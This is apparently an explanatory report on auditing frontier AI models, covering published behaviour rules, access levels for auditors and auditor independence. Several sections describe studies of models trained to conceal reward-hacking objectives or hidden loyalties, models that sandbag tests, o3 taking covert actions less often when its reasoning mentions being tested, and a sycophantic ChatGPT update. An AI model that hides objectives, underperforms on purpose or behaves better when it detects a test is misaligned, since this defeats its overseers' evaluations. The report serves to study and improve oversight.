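Detailed test reports can be useful immediately. In November 2026 OpenAI published a model card with test details for a program that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed it in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* as the first to give platforms the information they need to use such a system well. A platform needs to know the program's error rates before it decides what happens to a flagged account. If one image in 100,000 is abusive and a program wrongly flags one innocent image in 1,000, moderators will see about 100 false alarms for every real case.

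### Published rules for behaviour

Test scores show how a model performs under test, but outsiders also want to know how it is supposed to behave with the public. OpenAI has published rules for its models' behaviour, called the Model Spec, since 2024, and Anthropic has a similar document that it calls a constitution. These documents help outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a fault or a policy. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively in April 2025, the Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, so OpenAI could not easily present the behaviour as a design choice. It withdrew the update within days and admitted that its release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

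Researchers can also turn the rules into tests. Ahmed Ahmed, Kevin Klyman and colleagues did this in *SpecEval* (2025) for 16 models from six developers. They split the companies' documents into more than 100 statements, used a model to write prompts testing each one, and had the developer's own model judge whether the answers complied. They found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. A company can't easily dismiss a failure that its own model identified, but that model could miss other failures if it shares the tested model's blind spots.

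Rules can also conflict. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to favour one reasonable value over another. Twelve leading models disagreed strongly on over 70,000 of them. OpenAI's models were far more likely to all break the company's Model Spec on requests that produced such disagreement. But three AI judges agreed only moderately about what counted as a violation, so some of these failures may be due to the wording of the rules.

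OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five broad values, including honesty and human agency, and removed much of its detailed guidance on style. The company argued that more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions do not cover. The change may improve the models' behaviour but will probably make that behaviour harder for outsiders to test, because people who can usually agree on whether a model broke a formatting rule may not agree on whether it showed care.

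### Notices of changes

Companies often change a model without changing its name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. They first reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. But all their test numbers were prime, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the model might merely have switched its usual answer from "yes" to "no". When Chen, Zaharia and Zou added numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

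They could make the comparison only because OpenAI kept dated versions available to software developers. People who use a chatbot through its app generally get whatever version the company is running that day. A useful notice for them would give the date, the model, what changed, and test results from before and after the change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated October 7, does much of this for an update to two existing models, with sections on attacks, health questions, false statements and whether the models obey restrictions. Outsiders can repeat such tests and check for side effects the company did not look for, as long as the old version remains available.

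Earlier practice was often worse. Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models* (2025) describes how companies tend to disclose less with each update, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called "documentation drift". Some changes are also deliberately invisible to users. The Norwegian reviewers found that Anthropic had added a safeguard to Fable 5 that lowers its performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. An outsider who got a lower score than the system card's would not know whether the card was wrong or the safeguard had activated.

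### Usage figures and incident reports

Usage statistics show how many people a rare failure could affect. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI also reported that its updated model responded as intended in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm.

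OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, so the failure rate in ordinary ones was probably lower than 9%. Multiplying 9% by 1.2 million people, which gives 108,000 a week, would therefore probably overstate how many got a bad response. To estimate the harm, an outsider would also need the failure rate in ordinary conversations, along with the definitions and error rates of the software that classified the conversations. Outsiders could compare companies only if they all used the same definitions and published regularly. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, has argued that standard, regular disclosure is more useful for holding a company to account than disclosure on the company's own terms.

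An incident report lets outsiders compare what happened with what the company had predicted. It should identify the model version and safeguards, when the problem began, who noticed it and when, how many people or systems it affected, and what the company changed. Researchers could then try to reproduce the behaviour and test the fix. The report should also describe how the company looked for incidents, because four found in a search of 481 million transcripts mean something different from four that staff happened to notice. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news stories, so they miss most of what happens inside companies, and their totals cannot show how often a model fails.

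Laws now require developers to report some serious incidents to the authorities, but near misses can be just as informative. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a company may feel pressure to leave out a near miss because nobody was hurt, even if it revealed an important weakness. The paper also suggests that when a company removes sensitive details from an outside evaluator's report, the evaluator could state whether the missing material affects the report's conclusions.

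## What auditors can find with different kinds of access

An auditor could ask a developer for the details that system cards leave out, such as the full list of test runs. Whether the auditor could check the developer's claims about the model would depend on what the developer let the auditor see and do. The table draws mainly on Casper and colleagues, who describe which auditing methods each kind of access allows.

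| Access | What an auditor can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Run tests and try to provoke failures | Most rare failures, and the causes of an answer |
| Grey-box | Read how likely an answer is; sometimes train the model on chosen examples | Most of the model's internal activity |
| White-box | Use the weights to search for failures; examine and change internal activity; train the model freely | Where a behaviour came from, and what the developer knew about it |
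| Outside-the-box | Read the training data, code and internal test results; question staff | How the model behaves in situations nobody has tested |

### Black-box access

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 queries. If an auditor's queries resemble those of real users and are independent of each other, the chance of seeing the failure at least once in n queries is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

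If a model fails on one query in 10,000, an auditor who sends 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, and needs to send about 30,000 to reach 95%. A service that answers ten million queries a day would produce about 1,000 such failures daily.

Software can easily send 30,000 queries, but someone has to recognise the three or so bad answers that come back. A program that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would mix them with about 300 false alarms. The calculation also assumes that the auditor's queries can trigger the failure. If the failure happens only in a situation the auditor never thinks to try, a million queries may not reveal it.

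In their 2024 paper, Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Questioning a model can reveal flaws, but without further assumptions, no finite number of questions can show that it has none. The results depend on which questions the auditor thinks of, and a developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. The auditor also learns little about how to correct a failure. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

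Black-box access can give an auditor much more than a customer gets. Charnock and colleagues include in it "helpful-only" versions of the model without safety training, the model's raw written reasoning, and the ability to switch filters off. An auditor with these can tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter, but cannot see what inside the model produced an answer.

### Grey-box and white-box access

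An auditor who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words doesn't have to repeat a question as many times to find rare answers. If a dangerous one-word answer to a particular question has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the auditor can see that with a single query. The auditor still has to find the right question, and the probability of a longer answer is harder to work out because the model could phrase it in many ways.

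Some developers also let auditors train a model on examples the auditors choose. Casper and colleagues class this as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box unless the auditor can also change the measure of error used in training. Such training can help show whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or merely refuses to use it, because a small number of examples can undo much of its safety training.

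An auditor with access to the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the answer, which makes searching for failures much more efficient. According to Casper and colleagues, many black-box search methods estimate the same effects more slowly. An auditor can also change the activity inside the network directly, which provokes some failures more easily than any wording would. Good behavior under these changes is stronger evidence of safety than good answers to ordinary questions. But a failure that appears only under these changes may never occur in real use.

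Casper and colleagues hope that white-box access will let auditors find evidence that a model lacks a particular flaw. For example, a model might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a classifier could not tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was liberal or conservative, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to match the user's politics. This reasoning is sound, but a capable model will probably represent a user's stated politics internally whether or not it panders to the user. The test could then rarely clear a model, and failing it would be only weak evidence of pandering.

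### Outside-the-box access

Information about how a developer built and tested a model helps an auditor decide where to look. The developer's test results show which risks it has already examined, so the auditor can concentrate on others. The developer's records can also show what it did when a test went badly. Having the developer's working code saves time too, since finding the right settings for further training can take weeks or months.

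Auditors with access to training data can find problems that questioning the model misses. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a hidden loyalty in several models. Black-box audits, which rely on questioning the model, mostly missed it, but checks of the training data found the examples that caused it.

Outside-the-box access depends on what the developer kept and whether the auditor knows what to ask for. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents missed a set of transcripts, so an auditor given only the files in that search would also have missed the fourth incident.

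### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who haven't been told what the flaw is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model that the automated graders used in training had certain quirks, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks and conceal this. The model also exploited quirks it had only read about, which suggested it had learned a general objective of getting high scores.

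Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included studying the model's features, provoking revealing answers and searching the data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but the only team with black-box access lacked both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The data seems to have mattered a great deal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the interpretability tools that succeeded in earlier rounds of this game did so by helping auditors trace the model's odd behaviour back to its training data. In a real audit, though, the relevant data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible for the behaviour.

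Anthropic therefore tested whether its new general-purpose tool for reading a model's internal activity could help an auditor find the objective without the data. One copy of the model turns a snapshot of internal activity into a short text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that text. Training rewards texts that allow an accurate reconstruction. An auditor looking for a version of the same planted objective succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

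Other experiments with deeper access have been less encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that perform worse on a test than they can. One team trained five models, of which two underperformed on some tests and three were harmless. It gave some of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running classifiers on the models' internal activity. It correctly identified one underperforming model, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as underperforming. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it judged two of the five correctly, which is still worse than chance.

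Training on a single correct example was enough to restore the full performance of both underperforming models. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may care more about the restored score than about the reason for the low one. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to underperform in this simple way may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons.

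In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them repeat the search many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and gave the agent different tools. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

The agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat. The best tool, a black-box one that used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. White-box tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools of all kinds lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. However, the best black-box tools needed more control over the input format than a customer's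 chat window provides.

Some white-box tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. It followed false leads, or found a relevant clue but didn't infer what it meant. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger model or a human expert might have learned more from the same evidence.

How much a white-box tool adds also depends on whether the model explains itself truthfully. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Some models explained the rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some gave a false one. An auditing agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they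 were missing or false, the best white-box methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but several tools, including circuit tracing, gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I measures how much the tool's output adds to what the auditor already knows about the model's next decision from questioning the model. If the auditor can learn everything about that decision from the model's truthful explanation, I is zero and looking inside the model adds nothing.

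The way researchers build their test models can distort these results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models by a method that damaged their general abilities less. One white-box tool tended to improve most on the models whose abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but some tools may have looked useless partly because the test models were damaged. They also trained 163 versions of a general-purpose model to answer medical questions with a planted bias. All three of their white-box tools helped an auditing agent find a bias about race, but one made the agent worse at finding a bias about age.

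### Models that recognise a test

A model with evaluation awareness, meaning it can recognize when it is being tested, may behave differently in an audit than in ordinary use, though auditors usually assume that it behaves the same way in both. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained classifiers on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifiers identified the test more than 70% of the time for every model. They may have partly detected differences in style, and the result does not show that the models acted on the distinction.

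Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites more direct evidence from an experiment on the model o3 by OpenAI and Apollo, which tests models for deception. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's written reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

The o3 result may not hold for every model or kind of test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one study in which inserting or removing such remarks had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers, and another in which changing a model's evaluation awareness had effects that varied in size and direction.

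A model may also recognise a test without writing this down. Anthropic used a tool that describes a model's activations in text on a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. The tool's output suggested evaluation awareness 16% of the time, though the model never mentioned it. The rate was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. The tool sometimes invents details, and nobody can check its account of a model's beliefs against the truth. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support for the tool. When the researchers rewrote tests to be more realistic, its output suggested awareness less often, as we would expect if it measures something real.

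*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case, reported by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a model was aligned because the model seemed to recognise the test. For many models, *Propensity Inference* (2026) could not check whether they mentioned being tested, because their written reasoning was unavailable or available only in summary.

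Apollo argues from such evidence that outside evaluators need deeper access. Written reasoning reveals only part of the problem, and evaluators need the developer's help to edit a closed model's reasoning or suppress its internal signs of recognising a test. Apollo wants them to have at least the model's raw reasoning and internal activity, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to train the model. If a developer has a way to make its model treat a test as real, outside evaluators should be able to use it too. More generally, they should get the same access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it.

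Apollo tests models for the leading developers, so it has an interest in better access, and three of its staff were among Casper's co-authors in 2024. Its claim that evaluators must assume awareness always affects black-box results goes beyond the evidence. The conflicting studies still support its request, because evaluators can learn whether awareness changes a closed model's behaviour only by running these experiments on that model.

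### What "appropriate" access could mean

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that includes. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they match to the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Each level includes everything in the one before.

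| | Level 1: best practice | Level 2: state of the art | Level 3: more innovative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; helpful-only and earlier versions; raw reasoning; filters on or off | Training on the evaluator's examples; probabilities of words; responses of the filters | Internal activity; full control over further training; full access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in and excluded from the training data; system prompt; brief statements about internal tests; how well safeguards perform | Settings and tool configurations; detailed testing methods | Detailed make-up of the data; full internal reports and transcripts; thresholds of the filters |
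| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Exceptional gains, or releases that depend on the result |

Some evaluators have had less than even the first level of access. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had about a week. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed. Extra documents also help little if evaluators have no time to read them. But over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

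The levels are an interpretation of the code, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that meeting a level's standard may not be enough to comply with it. In January 2026, they thought developers could clearly provide the second level already, while no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Four months later, Apollo asked for access to models' internal activity as part of the minimum, whereas Charnock and colleagues reserve it for the third level. The two proposals differ mainly because Apollo is concerned with models that might deceive their testers, while Charnock and colleagues set levels for dangerous abilities in general and want access to rise with the risk.

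### Theft, cost and missing methods

Developers can give auditors white-box access without handing over a model's weights. They have good reason to protect the weights, because a thief could use them to run the model without its safeguards. An auditor can work at the developer's offices, or send instructions to software on the developer's servers that runs the analysis and returns only the results. Sealed computing environments called secure enclaves could add protection. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely see confidential records under contract.

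These arrangements reduce the risk but don't remove it. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal something about its size and design. Casper and colleagues describe designing software that is both flexible and secure enough for audits as an open problem. They also note that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to competitors, because developers regularly recruit each other's researchers. Auditors who work for several companies could still accidentally pass on what they have learned.

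Deeper access also takes time and money. Developers need staff to set it up and answer questions, and a long evaluation can delay a release. The sandbagging team spent 240 person-hours on five models and misjudged most of them. Anthropic's text-producing tool generates hundreds of tokens for each piece of internal activity it processes, which makes it impractical to run on every word of a long transcript. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate with the evaluators and agreeing on standard terms to avoid a new negotiation for each audit.

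The experiments with planted flaws raise a more serious objection, that auditors may not know how to use the access they ask for. An auditor with full access but unreliable tools could give the public unjustified confidence, the same danger Casper and colleagues see in poor black-box audits. Developing better methods will take practice. Researchers can get much of it on open-weight models, but tools that work on those may not work on the most capable closed models.

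The objection is also much stronger against some kinds of access than others. Raw reasoning, unfiltered versions of the model, training data and permission to train the model have all helped auditors without requiring them to interpret internal activity. An auditor with only 20 days would probably do best to ask for these first. The main exception is when the model may have recognised a test without saying so, because the written reasoning then gives no clue and the auditor has to examine the model's internal activity.

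## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor with all the access it asked for could still go easy on the company it audits. If the company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire it, an auditor that wants more work has a reason to judge the company favorably.

An auditor's independence depends on who selects the auditor, pays for the work, sets its scope, controls what the public sees, decides whether the contract continues, and responds to bad news. A developer can give up some of these powers and keep others, and at the end of 2025 developers kept most of them. As *Frontier AI Auditing* describes, outside assessment was voluntary, contracts were usually confidential, and developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading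 developers' industry body, describes outside assessments as a complement to the work of internal teams, for use "where appropriate", and in practice the developer has decided when that is.

Simple arithmetic shows how these powers interact. Say that future work for a client is worth V to an auditor, and that an unfavourable report lowers the chance of getting that work by d. If the auditor files a falsely favourable report instead, someone discovers this with probability p, which costs the auditor L. A purely self-interested auditor will file the false report if

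d × V > p × L

Suppose future work for the company is worth $1 million to the auditor, and an unfavourable report cuts the chance of getting it from 90% to 50%. Honesty then costs the auditor $400,000 on average. If getting caught lying would cost $2 million but happens only 5% of the time, lying costs $100,000 on average, which is less than honesty costs. The auditor would have to be caught at least 20% of the time to remove the financial incentive to lie. A reformer can make future work depend less on a favourable report by taking the hiring decision away from the company, or raise the chance of catching a lie by checking the auditor's work.

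Few auditors would reason this coldly, but auditors can be biased without intending to be. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues have argued that auditors closely involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing these arrangements changes what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. For most of these plants, a private firm visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams need new certification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000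 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

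- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

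To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated an error for each pollutant:

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

If an auditor reported 150 where the repeat visit found 200, and the standard deviation was 100, the error was −0.5. The researchers averaged each auditor's errors. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

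The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard, many of them just below the limit. The new rules made such false readings about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

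About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up. An honest report put those plants at the most risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat visits, a plant could pay an assigned auditor on the side. If auditors weren't assigned at random, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. An assigned auditor whose fee was too small could not afford to take the measurements. The researchers also found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

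### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and her colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other industries. The basic problem does carry over to AI, since an evaluator may also want to please a company that can drop it. But no one has shown that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did. They are more likely to soften the wording of a report or avoid a subject that would cause an argument, and the experiment offers little evidence about that.

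Repeat measurements would be harder to arrange for AI. Two teams can measure the sulphur dioxide from the same chimney with the same equipment, and they could run the same test of bioweapons knowledge if the developer kept the same version of the model available. But much of an AI audit is judgement, such as whether the evidence supports a rating of "low" risk, and there is no reading to compare that with. An accuracy bonus could push auditors towards the questions that are easiest to check.

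Random assignment also works best when there are many auditors. Gujarat's experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year. If only two or three organisations can evaluate a leading AI model properly, assigning one at random changes little.

Central payment would solve only part of the problem, because AI evaluators also depend on developers for access. Even if a foundation or government paid the whole cost of an evaluation, the developer would still decide who gets to see its next model. An evaluator's research and reputation depend on that access, so V in the formula would stay large.

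Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant that failed to submit an audit, whereas most AI audits are voluntary. In Gujarat, plants under both sets of rules knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day, just as an AI model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Paying auditors differently doesn't prevent this, because even an honest auditor can be fooled.

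### Financial auditing after Enron

Accountants have dealt with similar conflicts for much longer. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts. In 2000, Andersen had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. A common safeguard limits the share of an audit firm's income that can come from a single client, typically to 10% or 15%. Andersen would have met this limit, because Enron provided less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, but the money mattered far more to the Houston office that did the work.

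The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now makes the choice instead of management. The law restricted the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted to make companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it.

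Some evidence suggests that inspection works even when the client still pays the auditor. Several countries refused to let the board's inspectors in, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. In 2016 he reported that, among auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

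*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. This looks more practical in the short term than random assignment, because an inspector can be useful even with only a few auditors to inspect. But it would have to compete for the same scarce experts, and its board would need enough members from outside the AI and auditing industries to keep either industry from controlling it.

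### Four levels of assurance

Even an honest auditor can be sure only of what it had the time and access to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost figures for these levels are very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What could still escape notice | Protection of independence |
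|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, raw reasoning, filters on or off, some internal information | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems, safety documents, records of decisions, samples of logs and data, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Accreditation, varied sources of income, disclosed terms, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors |
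| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Payment from someone other than the company; an oversight body that reads unredacted reports |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks of computer hardware, unannounced inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

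At AAL-1, the auditor largely relies on what the company tells it. It might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that one system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report was among the first audits at this level.

An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the company's own tests, check that the tested model is the one on sale, and find out whether staff followed the rules for releasing it. This could catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results. It would also make the auditor less likely to examine only the flagship product and miss a more dangerous model that the company uses internally.

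At AAL-3, the auditor would track how the company uses its computing power, so that it could not easily hide a large training run. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume the company may be cheating, such as checking an agreement on AI between the United States and China. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible in January 2026, but the paper suggested that they might be during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

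The paper also recommends that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Silence would then count against the company, as it does in the unravelling argument, because the auditor, unlike most members of the public, knows exactly what it asked for and did not get.

The levels require outside payment only from AAL-3 upwards. That seems too high a threshold, because Gujarat's worst reporting came from short, cheap audits that the client paid for. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. It also warns that banning payment for favourable results is not enough, since an auditor may still fear losing future work or access. A levy on developers could fund a central pool like Gujarat's for audits at any level. Even several million dollars a year is small compared with the hundreds of millions it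 costs to develop a leading model.

### AEF-1 and the Forum's letter

Evaluators have also begun to set their own terms for agreements with developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard for these agreements called AEF-1. It calls for evaluators to disclose who they are, what they examined, how the developer limited their access or publication, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Under the standard, evaluators' pay must not depend on the results, and they must be free to choose their methods.

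SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop AEF-1, tests versions of a model as close as possible to what customers will get, including the tools and reasoning settings. It has also published a report on GPT-5.5, separate from OpenAI's. METR and the AI laboratory Transluce were other early adopters of AEF-1.

AEF-1 makes the terms of an evaluation much more visible, and readers can take into account any restrictions a company placed on the tests. But adoption is voluntary and evaluators wrote the standard themselves, so it still has no equivalent of the inspectors who check financial auditors.

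The stakes rose in September 2026, when Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and leaders of several other companies backed the idea. Days later, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as the heads of several evaluation organisations, which could gain work from the idea. The signatories set out five conditions:

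1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. A developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings.
2. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and able to speak directly to the company's board. The company can remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a limited time.
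4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them. Evaluators also need funding that they can count on after delivering bad news.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff.

The table compares these conditions with the two systems in Gujarat.

| Decision | Ordinary audits in Gujarat | The experiment | The Forum's letter |
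|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | Presumably the company, though it should admit several |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Anyone, if payment does not depend on the findings |
| Who sets the scope? | State rules | State rules | Evaluators choose their methods, within broad subjects that the letter lists |
| Who controls publication? | The report goes to the plant and the regulator | The same | The evaluator, after limited redaction |
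| Who can end the arrangement? | The plant, by hiring someone else | Not the plant | The company, but not as retaliation |
| What follows bad news? | The regulator can fine or close the plant | The same, with better evidence | The board may hear it, but nobody has to act |

The five conditions cover access and publication well, but selection and consequences poorly. A company could meet all five and still pick the independent organisations it expects to be most lenient. Using several evaluators makes this harder, and so would having someone other than management choose them. Anthropic partly did this when it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the reviewers of a risk report.

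### Criticism of the evaluators

Critics argue that evaluators cannot be independent while they rely on developers' goodwill. A company that disliked an evaluator's last report could say that it had no time to arrange access to the next model. Outsiders can't easily tell how often fear of losing access affects what evaluators publish, because they don't see the criticisms that evaluators withhold. But METR publicly judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support one of its conclusions, and Anthropic later gave METR more access.

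People also move between developers and evaluators, as they do in finance between companies and the bodies that oversee them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Defenders of such moves say that the people who know how to test advanced models are often those who helped build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a compromise in which lead auditors cannot hold shares in a company they audit, while its recent employees can do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. Such rules deal with money and loyalty better than with shared outlook, because people with the same training and friends may overlook the same risks even without a conflict of interest.

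Working inside a company could make this worse. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who get a badge, a desk and Friday drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But the conversations that make auditors effective also make it harder for them to stay detached. Replacing individual auditors every few years would help, though each replacement would have to learn how the company works.

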